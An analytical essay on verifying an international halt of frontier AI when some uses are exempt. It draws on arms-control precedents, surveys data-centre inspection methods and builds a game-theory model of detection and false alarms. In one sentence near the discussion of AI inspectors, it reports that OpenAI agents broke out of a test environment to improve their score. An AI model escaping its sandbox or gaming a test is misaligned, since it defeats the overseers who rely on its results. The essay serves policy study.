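Military and civilian uses of general-purpose models are hard to tell apart. Both run on the same chips, and developers train military and civilian models in much the same way until the final stages. Switching a model from one use to the other may take only a different request. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, whose inspectors could tell missile types apart by measuring neutrons. There is no comparable physical measurement for telling military AI from civilian AI.

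The difficulty depends on the stage of development, however. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applied the same two properties to foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, rated military and civilian algorithms as very hard to tell apart, data as hard, and compute as somewhat easier. Military hardware that uses a model was the easiest, because a missile launcher has few civilian uses. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) therefore goes too far when it describes civilian and military AI research as completely inseparable. But the parts that are easiest to recognize appear only after a developer has trained the model, which is too late for a rival that wants to stop the training.

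The integration of military and civilian AI is harder to dispute, because the same companies' models serve soldiers and civilians. Inspecting the servers that run these models could expose patient records, trade secrets and military plans.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept most of this for AI in general, but not for a project to build superintelligence. Such a project would need the largest data centers, which rivals could see, and nothing in the economy would depend on it yet. They concede that it might not need such data centers if developers learned to spread training across many sites or train with much less compute.

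Their exception suggests that a rival's ability to tell uses apart depends on the rule as well as on the technology. In a mutual suspension, a rival needs to tell exempt uses from suspended ones, and both groups can include civilian and military work. Under a size limit like the one in the MIRI draft, the rival doesn't have to judge a run's purpose. With an exemption for large defense runs, it would have to, and seeing a huge data center would no longer be enough to show that the pledge had been broken. A defense exemption also moves the disputed work into the buildings that governments least want foreigners to enter.

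Three older exemptions show how rivals have coped when a permitted activity closely resembled a forbidden one.

### "Peaceful" nuclear explosions

In the 1960s engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. Article V of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised that countries without nuclear weapons could share the benefits of such explosions under international observation. But the treaty forbade those countries to make any nuclear explosive themselves, whatever its purpose.

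India did not join the treaty, and its promises were looser. Canada had supplied a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States the heavy water to run it, both on condition that India use them only for peaceful purposes. India insisted that peaceful purposes could include explosions. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, the United States considered India's plans "tantamount" to developing a weapons capability.

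The warning signs were fairly clear. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) shows that a US satellite photographed the CIRUS site in 1966. The US diplomatic cable *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974) records that Washington restated its view of the peaceful-use condition to India in 1970. It also records that a Canadian regulator thought in 1972 that India could easily divert material for a first device and explain the loss as scrap or processing waste.

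India exploded a nuclear device on May 18, 1974, and called it peaceful. The test surprised the United States, partly because its intelligence agencies had not been looking for signs of one. Everyone could agree that a device had exploded, but not on its purpose. The scholars Abraham and Ramana write that there is no inherent technical difference between setting off a "peaceful" device and a weapon. The design resembled the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, according to Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion*. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. Dawn reported that Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control expert, later said India now admits it was testing a weapon design.

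The Soviet Union used peaceful nuclear explosions far more, setting off more than 120 between 1965 and 1988 for purposes such as putting out gas-well fires, creating underground storage and surveying the earth's crust. Many of these uses were genuine, which made the exemption harder to dismiss as a pretext.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons each. Without a matching limit on peaceful explosions, either could have tested a larger weapon away from its usual test site and called it excavation. They therefore signed a second treaty in 1976, which set the same limit for individual peaceful explosions and allowed groups of explosions totaling up to 1.5 megatons, according to NTI's *PNE Treaty*. But allowing groups meant that a party could detonate a secret device under cover of a large one, so observers would have more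 to do as the total yield rose, according to a US State Department record of the agreement.

The equal limits addressed part of the problem, because a party could no longer test a weapon above the limit by calling the explosion peaceful. They did not help anyone identify the purpose of an explosion below it. The observers never had a chance to use their methods under the treaty, which entered into force in December 1990, two years after the last Soviet peaceful explosion.

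The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty eventually removed the exemption by banning all nuclear explosions. China argued for keeping peaceful ones but gave way in 1996 in return for a clause that lets a later conference reconsider them by consensus. The treaty is not in force because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, but its monitoring network already operates. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes about 300 stations that listen for explosions and sample the air, and finds no known major failure. Under a total ban, analysts need to show only that a nuclear explosion happened, which their instruments can do.

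### Protective work with biological agents

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine. Unlike the later Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty sets no numerical limits, and whether the work is justified depends on what the laboratory intends to do.

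Outsiders had very little evidence for telling permitted work from a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters and microbes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the convention has no formal process for inspections.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and also made vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident, but the biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade the US government to give up biological weapons, at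 first found the Soviet account plausible. People can catch anthrax from contaminated meat, so the deaths alone were not enough to establish the cause.

The full extent of the program became clear only when people who had worked in it defected, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. They could report what the institutes were trying to achieve, which photographs of fermenters could not show. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

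The allowance later caused trouble for the United States. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefense projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and the Pentagon had built a small plant from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. Defense officials also planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. The government maintained that the projects were defensive and legal. Critics replied that Washington would have treated the same work in another country as evidence of a weapons program. They were probably right, because testing a defense against a weapon can require making a small amount of the weapon.

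Earlier that year the United States had rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly to protect commercial secrets. It wanted others to believe its account of its laboratories but would not let them check it under the proposed rules. A state that trains a model to attack networks in order to test its own defenses would be in a similar position.

### Fuel for naval reactors

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for their nuclear material, but the treaty doesn't ban nuclear-powered submarines. Paragraph 14 of the agency's standard inspection agreement therefore lets a state withdraw material from inspection while using it for a military purpose that the treaty allows, such as fueling a submarine.

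The state must promise not to make explosives from the material. It must also tell the agency the amount and composition of what it has withdrawn, and return the material to inspection when the military use ends. The agency must agree to the timing and reporting arrangements, but it has no right to approve the military activity or learn classified details about it. Outsiders would see uranium leave the accounts and, perhaps years later, see some of it return, but they would have to trust the state in between.

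That gap could be large enough to matter. American and British submarines run on highly enriched uranium, and a single reactor holds many times the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

No country had used the clause when Australia announced in 2021 that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, so there is no track record to show whether countries would use the clause to cheat. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or make the fuel itself, and it would receive sealed reactors that need no refueling. These conditions would make diversion much harder, but China has objected that the transfer would set a dangerous precedent. Brazil is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine and has discussed special arrangements with the agency. In 2018 Iran told the agency that it had decided to build naval reactors in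 the future.

If Australia and Iran each withdrew nuclear fuel under the same clause, their reports to the agency could look identical. Western governments would presumably believe Australia and suspect Iran, and China might do the opposite. Each government could infer little about intent from the withdrawal itself, so it would rely on what it already believed about the country. A rival would have the same problem with an AI exemption that required a state to declare how many chips it had set aside for defense, but not what it used them for.

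### When an honest state looks like a cheat

A rival can also suspect too much. Its detection rate is the chance that it notices a real violation in a given period, and its false-alarm rate is the chance that it mistakes a complying party for a violator in that period. If the rival in the earlier example treated every busy data center as a violation, its detection rate would be 90% with or without the exemption. But the exemption would raise its false-alarm rate from 10% to 80%, so it would accuse 64 of the 80 honest states instead of eight. If it ignored busy data centers to avoid these false alarms, it would miss all 18 cheating states that had one.

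The Soviet reaction to the US Space Shuttle was a false alarm of this kind. Soviet officials feared that the shuttle could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow or attack their satellites, and they repeatedly asked to include it in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe recount that the Americans insisted the shuttle would never serve as a weapon but struggled to prove it. The suspicion helped persuade Soviet leaders to build an expensive shuttle of their own.

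Past deception had much worse consequences for Iraq. According to Baker, Iraq had come close to developing nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War despite inspections. Other governments therefore had good reason to distrust it afterward, and strong distrust can make even an ambiguous purchase look like proof. In 2002 the US government presented Iraq's purchases of aluminum tubes as evidence that it was building centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to artillery rockets. After the 2003 invasion, investigators concluded that the specialists had been right and that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear program.

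Better instruments reduce such errors but do not eliminate them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter that uses the regular rhythm of training to distinguish it from ordinary use of a model. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute reading, an honest data center would trigger about three false alarms a day, so their method combines many readings before raising an alarm. Some permitted work, such as running a model on a large batch of test questions, may have a similar rhythm and could still look like training. If the exemption allowed some training, a correct reading would not show whether the training was exempt.

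An honest state therefore has a reason of its own to accept inspection. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would use the Non-Proliferation Treaty to steal industrial secrets. But they also saw that inspections would show the Soviets that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack. A defense ministry with an exempt AI data center could benefit in the same way, though it would have far more secrets to protect than a civilian nuclear plant did.

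## What inspectors can check inside exempt data centers

A defense ministry could let foreign inspectors into its exempt data center to prove that it uses the site only as the exemption allows. The inspectors would have to establish three things, each harder than the last: how much compute the site holds, whether its chips are training models or running them, and what people use the running models for.

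What inspectors must check depends on the exemption. If it caps the number of chips at a listed site, they only need to count the chips. If it lets the site run existing models but not train new ones, they must also rule out training. If it is limited to a purpose, such as "diagnosing patients" or "national defense", they must find out what the models are used for, and the methods for doing so are the weakest.

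*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by Scher and Thiergart of MIRI, estimates how long a government would need to prepare each verification method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, sorts the main methods into six "layers": security features built into AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could verify compliance on its own.

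The preparation times below are Scher and Thiergart's.

| Method | What it can show | Preparation, from November 2024 | Difficulty at an exempt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Size and growth of the site | Under 1 year | They show nothing of what the computers do |
| Chip registry and counts | Number of chips | Under 1 year | Inspectors must enter |
| Limits on links between chips | That the chips cannot take part in a large training run | Under 1 year | Little use if the exemption allows training |
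| Recorded patterns of power and traffic | That the site is doing its usual work | Under 2 years | Inspectors must see some code first |
| Rerunning logged work | That declared work took place | 1–5 years | The logs contain the site's main secrets |
| Filters on requests and answers | Kind of use | 1–2 years, and 1–4 to prove the filter is running | Somebody must read what the filter flags |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever the staff know | Under 1 year | Staff are few and carefully vetted |
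| National intelligence | Potentially anything | Under 1 year | The site is well guarded |

Some methods rated at two years may still not be ready, even though two years have passed since then, because the estimates assume that somebody does the work. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the technical problems were getting little or no attention. They list grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for research on tamper-proof monitoring devices, and an expected $2–10 million more in 2025 for hardware methods generally. Today's much stronger coding models could speed up the software work, but they would help less with making and installing sensors, and every AI chip might need its own.

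### How much compute the site holds

Exempt sites are listed, so a rival knows where they are and can check their declared size with satellite images. If the images show that a site declared at 10,000 chips has added enough cooling for 30,000, the rival has good reason to ask why. Electricity records can also show this growth.

Neither method separates AI chips from other computers. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers apart from other computing, partly because other power-hungry work in the same building would distort the readings. Hospitals and ministries may well run their AI next to patient records and payroll, which would make their power use a poor guide to how much AI they have.

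Counting chips is more direct. Owners register each chip and its location, inspectors visit to compare a random sample with the register, and cameras watch for chips coming or going between visits. A small sample is enough: if 5% of the chips on the register were missing, a check of 100 random entries would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one missing chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

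Inspectors could also work remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video tours in which a remote auditor directs the camera, and rates them as relatively established but relatively invasive. A less invasive option is to have the chip answer signals from servers around the world and estimate its location from the delays. This would suit a military site, since the rival would learn only the chip's approximate location. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that this method was two to four years away, and doubted that existing chips could protect the secret key that proves their identity.

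A correct count at the exempt site does not rule out other chips elsewhere. New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the high-speed memory the chips need, and only one makes the machines that print their finest features. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for even after a thorough effort to trace their owners.

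### Whether the chips are training or running models

Training a model and running one both consist of basic arithmetic, so a chip doing one looks much like a chip doing the other. The clearest difference is how much data the chips exchange. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data as they repeatedly combine their adjustments to the model. Answering a user's question takes a much smaller group of chips, which receives some text and sends some back.

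Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site's chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything outside it. A pod that produces 50,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at four bytes each, needs an outgoing connection of 200 kilobytes a second. Suppose several pods tried to train a model with 100 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), exchanging a two-byte adjustment for each parameter. Every exchange would involve 200 gigabytes and take more than 11 days at that speed. A large training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

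Inspectors can check the cables and networking equipment without reading any code, so this is one of the few technical methods that operators of a secretive site might accept soon. It makes some permitted uses harder, because images and video need faster connections than text. A hospital that reads scans might need an allowance for faster connections. The method will also become less reliable if developers succeed in training large models with much less communication, which some are trying to do.

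Power use and network traffic also give inspectors clues about what a site is running. Scher and Thiergart think that a well-funded state could disguise these patterns if inspectors saw only the measurements. They propose that inspectors review the site's code once, record its normal power use and traffic, and then watch for departures from that baseline. Inspectors would have to review the code again after any substantial software change. A cyber command that updates its model every month would therefore have to show outsiders its code every month, though using a neutral inspector who lived on site and had little contact with home would reduce the risk of leaks.

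*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data center's AI clusters and the outside world. This produces raw evidence of how the operator used its chips, which inspectors could compare with the operator's own account. Taps on the connections between individual chips would show more, but Baker and colleagues say the strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware right next to the chips.

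In the most informative method, the operator logs the data, code and intermediate results of its work. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen segments on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. If the logged work is genuine and accounts for nearly all the time the chips were available, too little time is left for a forbidden training run.

Over 30 days, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁴ operations, the size at which the MIRI draft's ban begins, takes roughly 700,000 chip-hours at typical efficiency, so the accounts of chip use would have to be accurate to within about 10% to reveal one. Honest records can be off by more than that, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 times as many.

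If the exemption allows training for defense, inspectors also have to judge what a run is for. Rerunning helps because the trusted computers receive the training data and could check whether it suits the declared purpose. Measurements of power or traffic could not show the run's purpose.

### What people use the running models for

Even if inspectors confirm that a cyber command has 10,000 chips and only runs an existing model, the model could be searching for flaws in the ministry's own networks or in a rival's.

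Scher and Thiergart's main proposal for checking use is a filter like the ones AI companies already run to block harmful requests. One government writes the filter, and the other runs it on all of the model's inputs and outputs. The filter sends back only "permitted" or "not permitted". Scher and Thiergart estimate it would add less than 10% to the cost of running the model. It also requires inspectors to know where every copy of the model is, which probably means confining the model's files to a few monitored sites.

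The filter doesn't have to be very sensitive. If it flagged only 1% of forbidden requests, and a violation took 500 of them, it would have a 99.3% chance of flagging at least one. This assumes its errors are independent. A filter that consistently missed one kind of request could miss all 500.

False alarms are a harder problem. At a site that handles a million requests a day, a filter that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms daily. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a multinational committee could examine the flagged requests on computers with no outside connection. At a hospital, the committee would see patient records, and at a cyber command it might see descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses in the command's own networks.

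Inspectors may not be able to tell a request's purpose even if they understand its content perfectly. Scher and Thiergart note that a filter could enforce "no cybersecurity" more easily than "no offensive cyber operations". A defense exemption needs the second rule, but defenders and attackers search for the same flaws. Similarly, a request to plan fuel deliveries could be for flood relief or an invasion.

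The other technical methods contribute less. Baker and colleagues consider measurements such as power draw too coarse to distinguish between kinds of deployment. Rerunning a request can confirm that a declared model gave a particular answer, but someone still has to decide whether the request was exempt. Baker and colleagues' main methods also concern work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and many critical uses would be far smaller.

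Proposals for AI agreements have mostly dealt with problems other than checking what people do with a permitted model. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors, and their comparison has no separate category for such checks. The closest entries are identity checks on the customers of computing companies and licenses for developers or users, each of which appears in two of the eight sets. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates video checks of a chip's location as relatively established, but lists one check on end use, auditing the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to customers, as novel.

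Baker and colleagues explain that a cheating party will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to notice, so one weak check can lower the overall detection rate. If inspectors would catch extra chips 95% of the time, forbidden training 90% and forbidden use 30%, they would catch a careful cheat about 30% of the time, and better chip counts would not raise that rate.

An exemption may also prevent inspectors from shutting down computing they cannot verify. Koopmanschap and Barten believe inspectors can keep known data centers under control, largely because they can switch off any chips whose work they cannot verify and, as a last resort, the whole facility. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could shut down AI data centers without much collateral damage. That may be true of a developer's training cluster, but inspectors may have to leave a hospital or a missile-warning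 center running while they are still unsure what its chips are doing.

### Employees and intelligence agencies

People who work at a site often know what it is for, as the defectors from the Soviet biological weapons program did, and inspectors can draw on that knowledge without new technology. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees read parts of their employer's declarations in confidence, meet inspectors regularly in person, and report violations anonymously for a reward. Scher and Thiergart would add guarantees of asylum. Inspectors could also interview staff who have not come forward and look for inconsistencies between their accounts.

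These methods work best when a violation involves many people. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 on Gemini. Running an existing model for a forbidden purpose takes far fewer people than developing one. A defense ministry can also choose staff for their loyalty and prosecute them for disclosing secrets, and it is very unlikely to let a foreign government question them freely. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting interviews to a narrow list of agreed questions. They also warn that automation will reduce the number of potential witnesses, which is a greater concern now that AI writes most of the code at some laboratories.

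Intelligence agencies can investigate these sites without the other side's permission by recruiting sources, intercepting messages and breaking into networks. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. However, an exempt military site is one of the hardest targets. The evidence may also be difficult to use because showing it to other governments can expose the source, so a rival might be certain of a violation but unable to convince anyone else.

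### Transparency against security

Inspectors could answer more of these questions if they could go anywhere and read anything. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments seldom allow that. Under an arms agreement, monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that the monitored state would rather comply (the transparency requirement). It also must not reveal so much that the other state would do better to exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than to keep the agreement (the security requirement).

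Inspections must be thorough enough to satisfy the rival without exposing the host's sensitive information. Suppose a rival will join a suspension only if inspections would catch at least 70% of violations. A civilian hospital group could perhaps allow inspections that catch up to 90%, so any level between 70% and 90% would suit both sides. A cyber command might be unable to go beyond 50% without exposing its defenses, in which case no level of inspection would satisfy both governments, even if both intend to comply.

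As in Vaynman and Volpe's account, the conflict between inspection and secrecy is worse for activities that resemble civilian work or take place close to other secrets. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that it is also worse for activities that are small, quick or spread over many places, because inspectors must look more closely. They compare a ban on making fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Factories that make fissile material are large, slow and few, so inspectors can monitor them without seeing much else. Turning the material into weapons is small-scale work that could happen at many military bases, so a ban on it would require inspecting all of them. Limits on large AI training runs resemble the first ban, and limits on what soldiers may ask a model resemble the second.

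Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence begins with Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count. Agreements of the early 1970s also relied on what each side could observe from outside, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out.

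In these cases, the conflict recurs across very different states and weapons. Their arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how important the cases are, not how much spending the conflict caused, since governments had other reasons to arm.

Coe and Vaynman's model may even be too optimistic about exempt data centers. In it, a state with no other secrets to protect can always be transparent enough to make an agreement possible. But the model assumes that inspectors can miss a violation but never mistake honest behavior for one. Exempting data centers by purpose makes such mistakes likely, even if inspectors can read every request.

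Scher and Thiergart advise against building AI data centers on sensitive military sites, to reduce the conflict between inspection and military secrecy. But an exemption for the armed forces encourages building them there.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers a partial solution. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site on another member's territory, including a military base. The host cannot refuse, but it can limit what the inspectors see. It may remove documents, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict chemical tests to whether certain listed substances are present. It can ask inspectors to choose a number of rooms at random instead of visiting all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden part is unrelated to a violation.

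Managed access would work well for counting chips. A ministry could cover its screens and labels, let inspectors pick 20 server racks at random, and open only those. It could also let them examine the cables between pods while hiding the rest of the room. Managed access would work much less well for checking how people use the models, because inspectors would need to see the requests and answers that the ministry most wants to hide. Even reading a request may not show whether it is allowed, as testing a chemical sample can show whether it contains a nerve agent, because the same request can be either exempt or forbidden.

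The Chemical Weapons Convention's record is encouraging but only partly relevant. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent, noting that members declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities and that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. But governments had agreed to give up those plants, whereas an exempt data center stays in operation. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rules for managing access to a suspect military site went untested in a real dispute.

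### Devices that report only whether a party kept the rule

Chemical weapons inspectors can set their analyzers to report only matches with a list of relevant substances, so a company's other chemicals stay secret. Researchers hope to build a similar tool for inspecting AI.

Inspectors can check the host's models, logs and data on a small computing cluster that both governments guard. The inspecting government supplies the computers and makes sure nobody has altered them, while the host controls the building and everything that leaves it. An agreed program tests the material and outputs only "pass" or "fail". Another method uses Confidential Computing, a feature of some AI chips that runs an approved program on protected data and signs the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined for confidential safety tests.

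Rivals would need much stronger security than such a trial did. Baker and colleagues describe the record of secure chips as mixed at best, and neither the United States nor China would readily trust a chip the other had designed. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s with more secure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A suspension with few exempt sites could cost less. At the same price per chip, equipping one site with 10,000 secure chips would cost $300 million.

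A device of this kind can apply a rule only if the rule is written as a measurable test, such as whether any training run exceeded 10²⁴ operations. For it to check whether a use was necessary for national defense, negotiators would have to replace that question with something measurable, such as a list of approved models and tasks.

A "fail" would also start a dispute, because the host could blame a fault in the device and the rival would want to see the evidence. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then conducting a focused investigation, then making more intrusive checks, and finally pausing the chips temporarily. Each step would require the host to reveal or give up more of what the exemption protects.

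An AI inspector might handle vaguer rules. It could read a ministry's requests, ask follow-up questions, and report a verdict. The host would then erase the inspector's memory. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that AI could do such confidential work within one to four years, if it could resist manipulation. Baker and colleagues were unsure in 2025 when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough. Capability is now a smaller concern than trust, because two rivals would have to trust the same agent inside their most sensitive data centers, only months after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment to improve their score.

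## How exemptions affect the incentive to keep the pledge

Inspectors at exempt data centers will miss some violations and mistake some honest work for cheating. A government that expects to get away with cheating has less reason to keep its pledge, and so does one that expects false accusations however it behaves. A simple game-theory model can show how often these errors can occur before the pledge fails.

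### A repeated game

Suppose two states, A and B, have pledged to halt their frontier AI. In each period of, say, six months, a state either halts its AI or runs it. The table gives the value of one period to each state, in arbitrary units.

| | B halts | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A runs | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

This is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, so A will halt only if cheating now would cost it enough later.

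Three numbers determine that loss. The first, δ (delta), is the weight A gives the next period relative to the present one. At δ = 0.8, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.8 now if it comes in the next period and 0.64 if it comes two periods away. A government that expects to lose office soon, or expects AI to decide the rivalry within a year, has a low δ. The other two are B's detection rate, *d*, and its false-alarm rate, *f*, in each period. Any suspicion, right or wrong, ends the pledge, and both states then run their AI in every later period. To keep the algebra short, assume that B always keeps the pledge and that A never wrongly suspects it.

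After a collapse A gets 1 per period, so it is enough to count what A gets above 1. That is 2 for a period of honest halting and 4 for a period of secret running. Let *V* be the total value to A of keeping the pledge. A gets 2 now, and the pledge survives into the next period with probability 1 − *f*:

*V* = 2 + δ(1 − *f*)*V*, so *V* = 2 ÷ (1 − δ(1 − *f*))

If A cheats for one period and then returns to halting, it gets 4 now, but the pledge survives with probability 1 − *d*. Keeping the pledge therefore pays only if:

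*V* ≥ 4 + δ(1 − *d*)*V*

Putting in the value of *V* gives 2(1 − δ(1 − *d*)) ≥ 4(1 − δ(1 − *f*)), which simplifies to:

δ(1 + *d* − 2*f*) ≥ 1

A state that plans to cheat in every period faces the same condition.

| Monitoring | *d* | *f* | 1 + *d* − 2*f* | Lowest δ at which keeping the pledge pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Misses three violations in four | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
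| Catches half, with some false alarms | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.77 |
| Catches half, with more false alarms | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | None below 1 |

In the last row the pledge fails no matter how patient A is. An honest state would gain 2 per period for an average of four periods before facing a false accusation, for a total of 8. A state that cheated every time would last only two periods on average, but it would gain 4 in each and also total 8. Since A values earlier gains more, it would cheat. The pledge fails in the same way whenever *d* is no more than twice *f*.

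### What an exemption changes

An exemption can lower *d*, raise *f* or do both, depending on how B treats ambiguous evidence. If B treated every busy data center in the earlier example as a violation, its detection rate would be 90%, and its false-alarm rate would be 10% with no exemption, 30% with a narrow one and 80% with a broad one. To keep the pledge, A would then need a δ of at least about 0.59 with no exemption and about 0.77 with the narrow one, while no δ would be high enough with the broad one.

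With these payoffs, a cheating state has to be more than twice as likely as an honest one to produce the evidence that ends the pledge. B could be more forgiving and act on only one busy data center in four. Under the broad exemption, that would cut the false-alarm rate from 80% to 20%, but it would also cut the detection rate from 90% to 22.5%, which is still far less than twice the false-alarm rate. Leniency cannot make up for poor evidence because it lowers both rates by the same proportion.

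B can also wait for more evidence. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) analyzes repeated games in which players see each other's actions but not the strategies behind them, and punish only when a statistical test indicates that someone has deviated. A strict test produces few false alarms, but it takes a long time to detect cheating when each piece of evidence is weak, and the cheating state continues to gain in the meantime.

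Exemptions can also improve the payoffs. Suppose an exemption for hospitals raises the value of a mutual halt from 3 to 3.5 for each side and changes nothing else. With *d* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.1, the δ that A needs to keep the pledge falls from 0.77 to 0.64. If the exemption also makes cheating harder to notice, this benefit shrinks, and it disappears once *d* falls to 0.34. A well-designed exemption can therefore strengthen a pledge even if it makes monitoring somewhat worse.

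An exemption for military frontier models could easily weaken the incentive to keep the pledge. If each state still had to fear the other's exempt AI, a mutual halt might be worth only 2. If the other payoffs stayed the same, *d* would then have to be more than four times *f*.

### What the game leaves out

The two states in the game are equal, but a leader has more to lose from a halt. Suppose A is ahead and would get 2 per period instead of 1 if both ran their AI. With *d* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.1, A would need a δ of about 0.91 to keep the pledge, compared with 0.77 if the states were equal. The pledge ends when either state breaks it, so it depends on the more reluctant one.

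A gap between the parties gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower gets most of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader. This source runs out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates for the United States and China.

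The game also leaves out mistaken suspicion of B. If A wrongly suspects B as often as B wrongly suspects A, the third case in the table requires a δ of about 0.85 instead of 0.77.

The model assumes that the first suspicion ends the pledge, which is a harsher response than most governments would choose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a model with the same simplification and acknowledges that real conduct varies by degrees, from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data center. If a suspicion suspended the pledge for five periods instead of ending it, honest states could recover from a false alarm. But the punishment for cheating would be lighter, so the required δ in the third case would rise from 0.77 to about 0.87. The detection rate would still have to be more than twice the false-alarm rate. A response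 that produces better evidence, such as an extra inspection, would help more than a shorter punishment.

The game's most serious omission is that cheating could give a state a permanent lead. In the game, B can limit its losses by running its own AI as soon as it notices the cheating. If a single unnoticed period of cheating instead gave A a lasting lead, worth 5 in every later period, A would keep the pledge only if δ × *d* were at least 0.5, even with no false alarms. A detection rate of 25%, which was enough to deter a fairly patient state before, would no longer deter any state.

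In Gan's model, a country that advances in secret gains only if it reaches the other's frozen capability before the other finds out and restarts. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. But computing power continues to grow during the pause, so the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years, and monitoring has to find violations faster. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to either country.

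Doubling the cost of monitoring in that example makes the agreement impossible from the first day, and an exemption that doubled the inspectors' work would have the same effect. The exemption might do more damage, because Gan assumes that every reported violation is real, whereas exemptions also cause false alarms. Even if the agreement were just strong enough to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

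### Why a costly escape clause can help

The analysis so far assumes that the temptation to cheat is the same in every period. In practice, it would jump after a terrorist attack or a wave of hacking, and a pledge that had held for years could collapse within a month.

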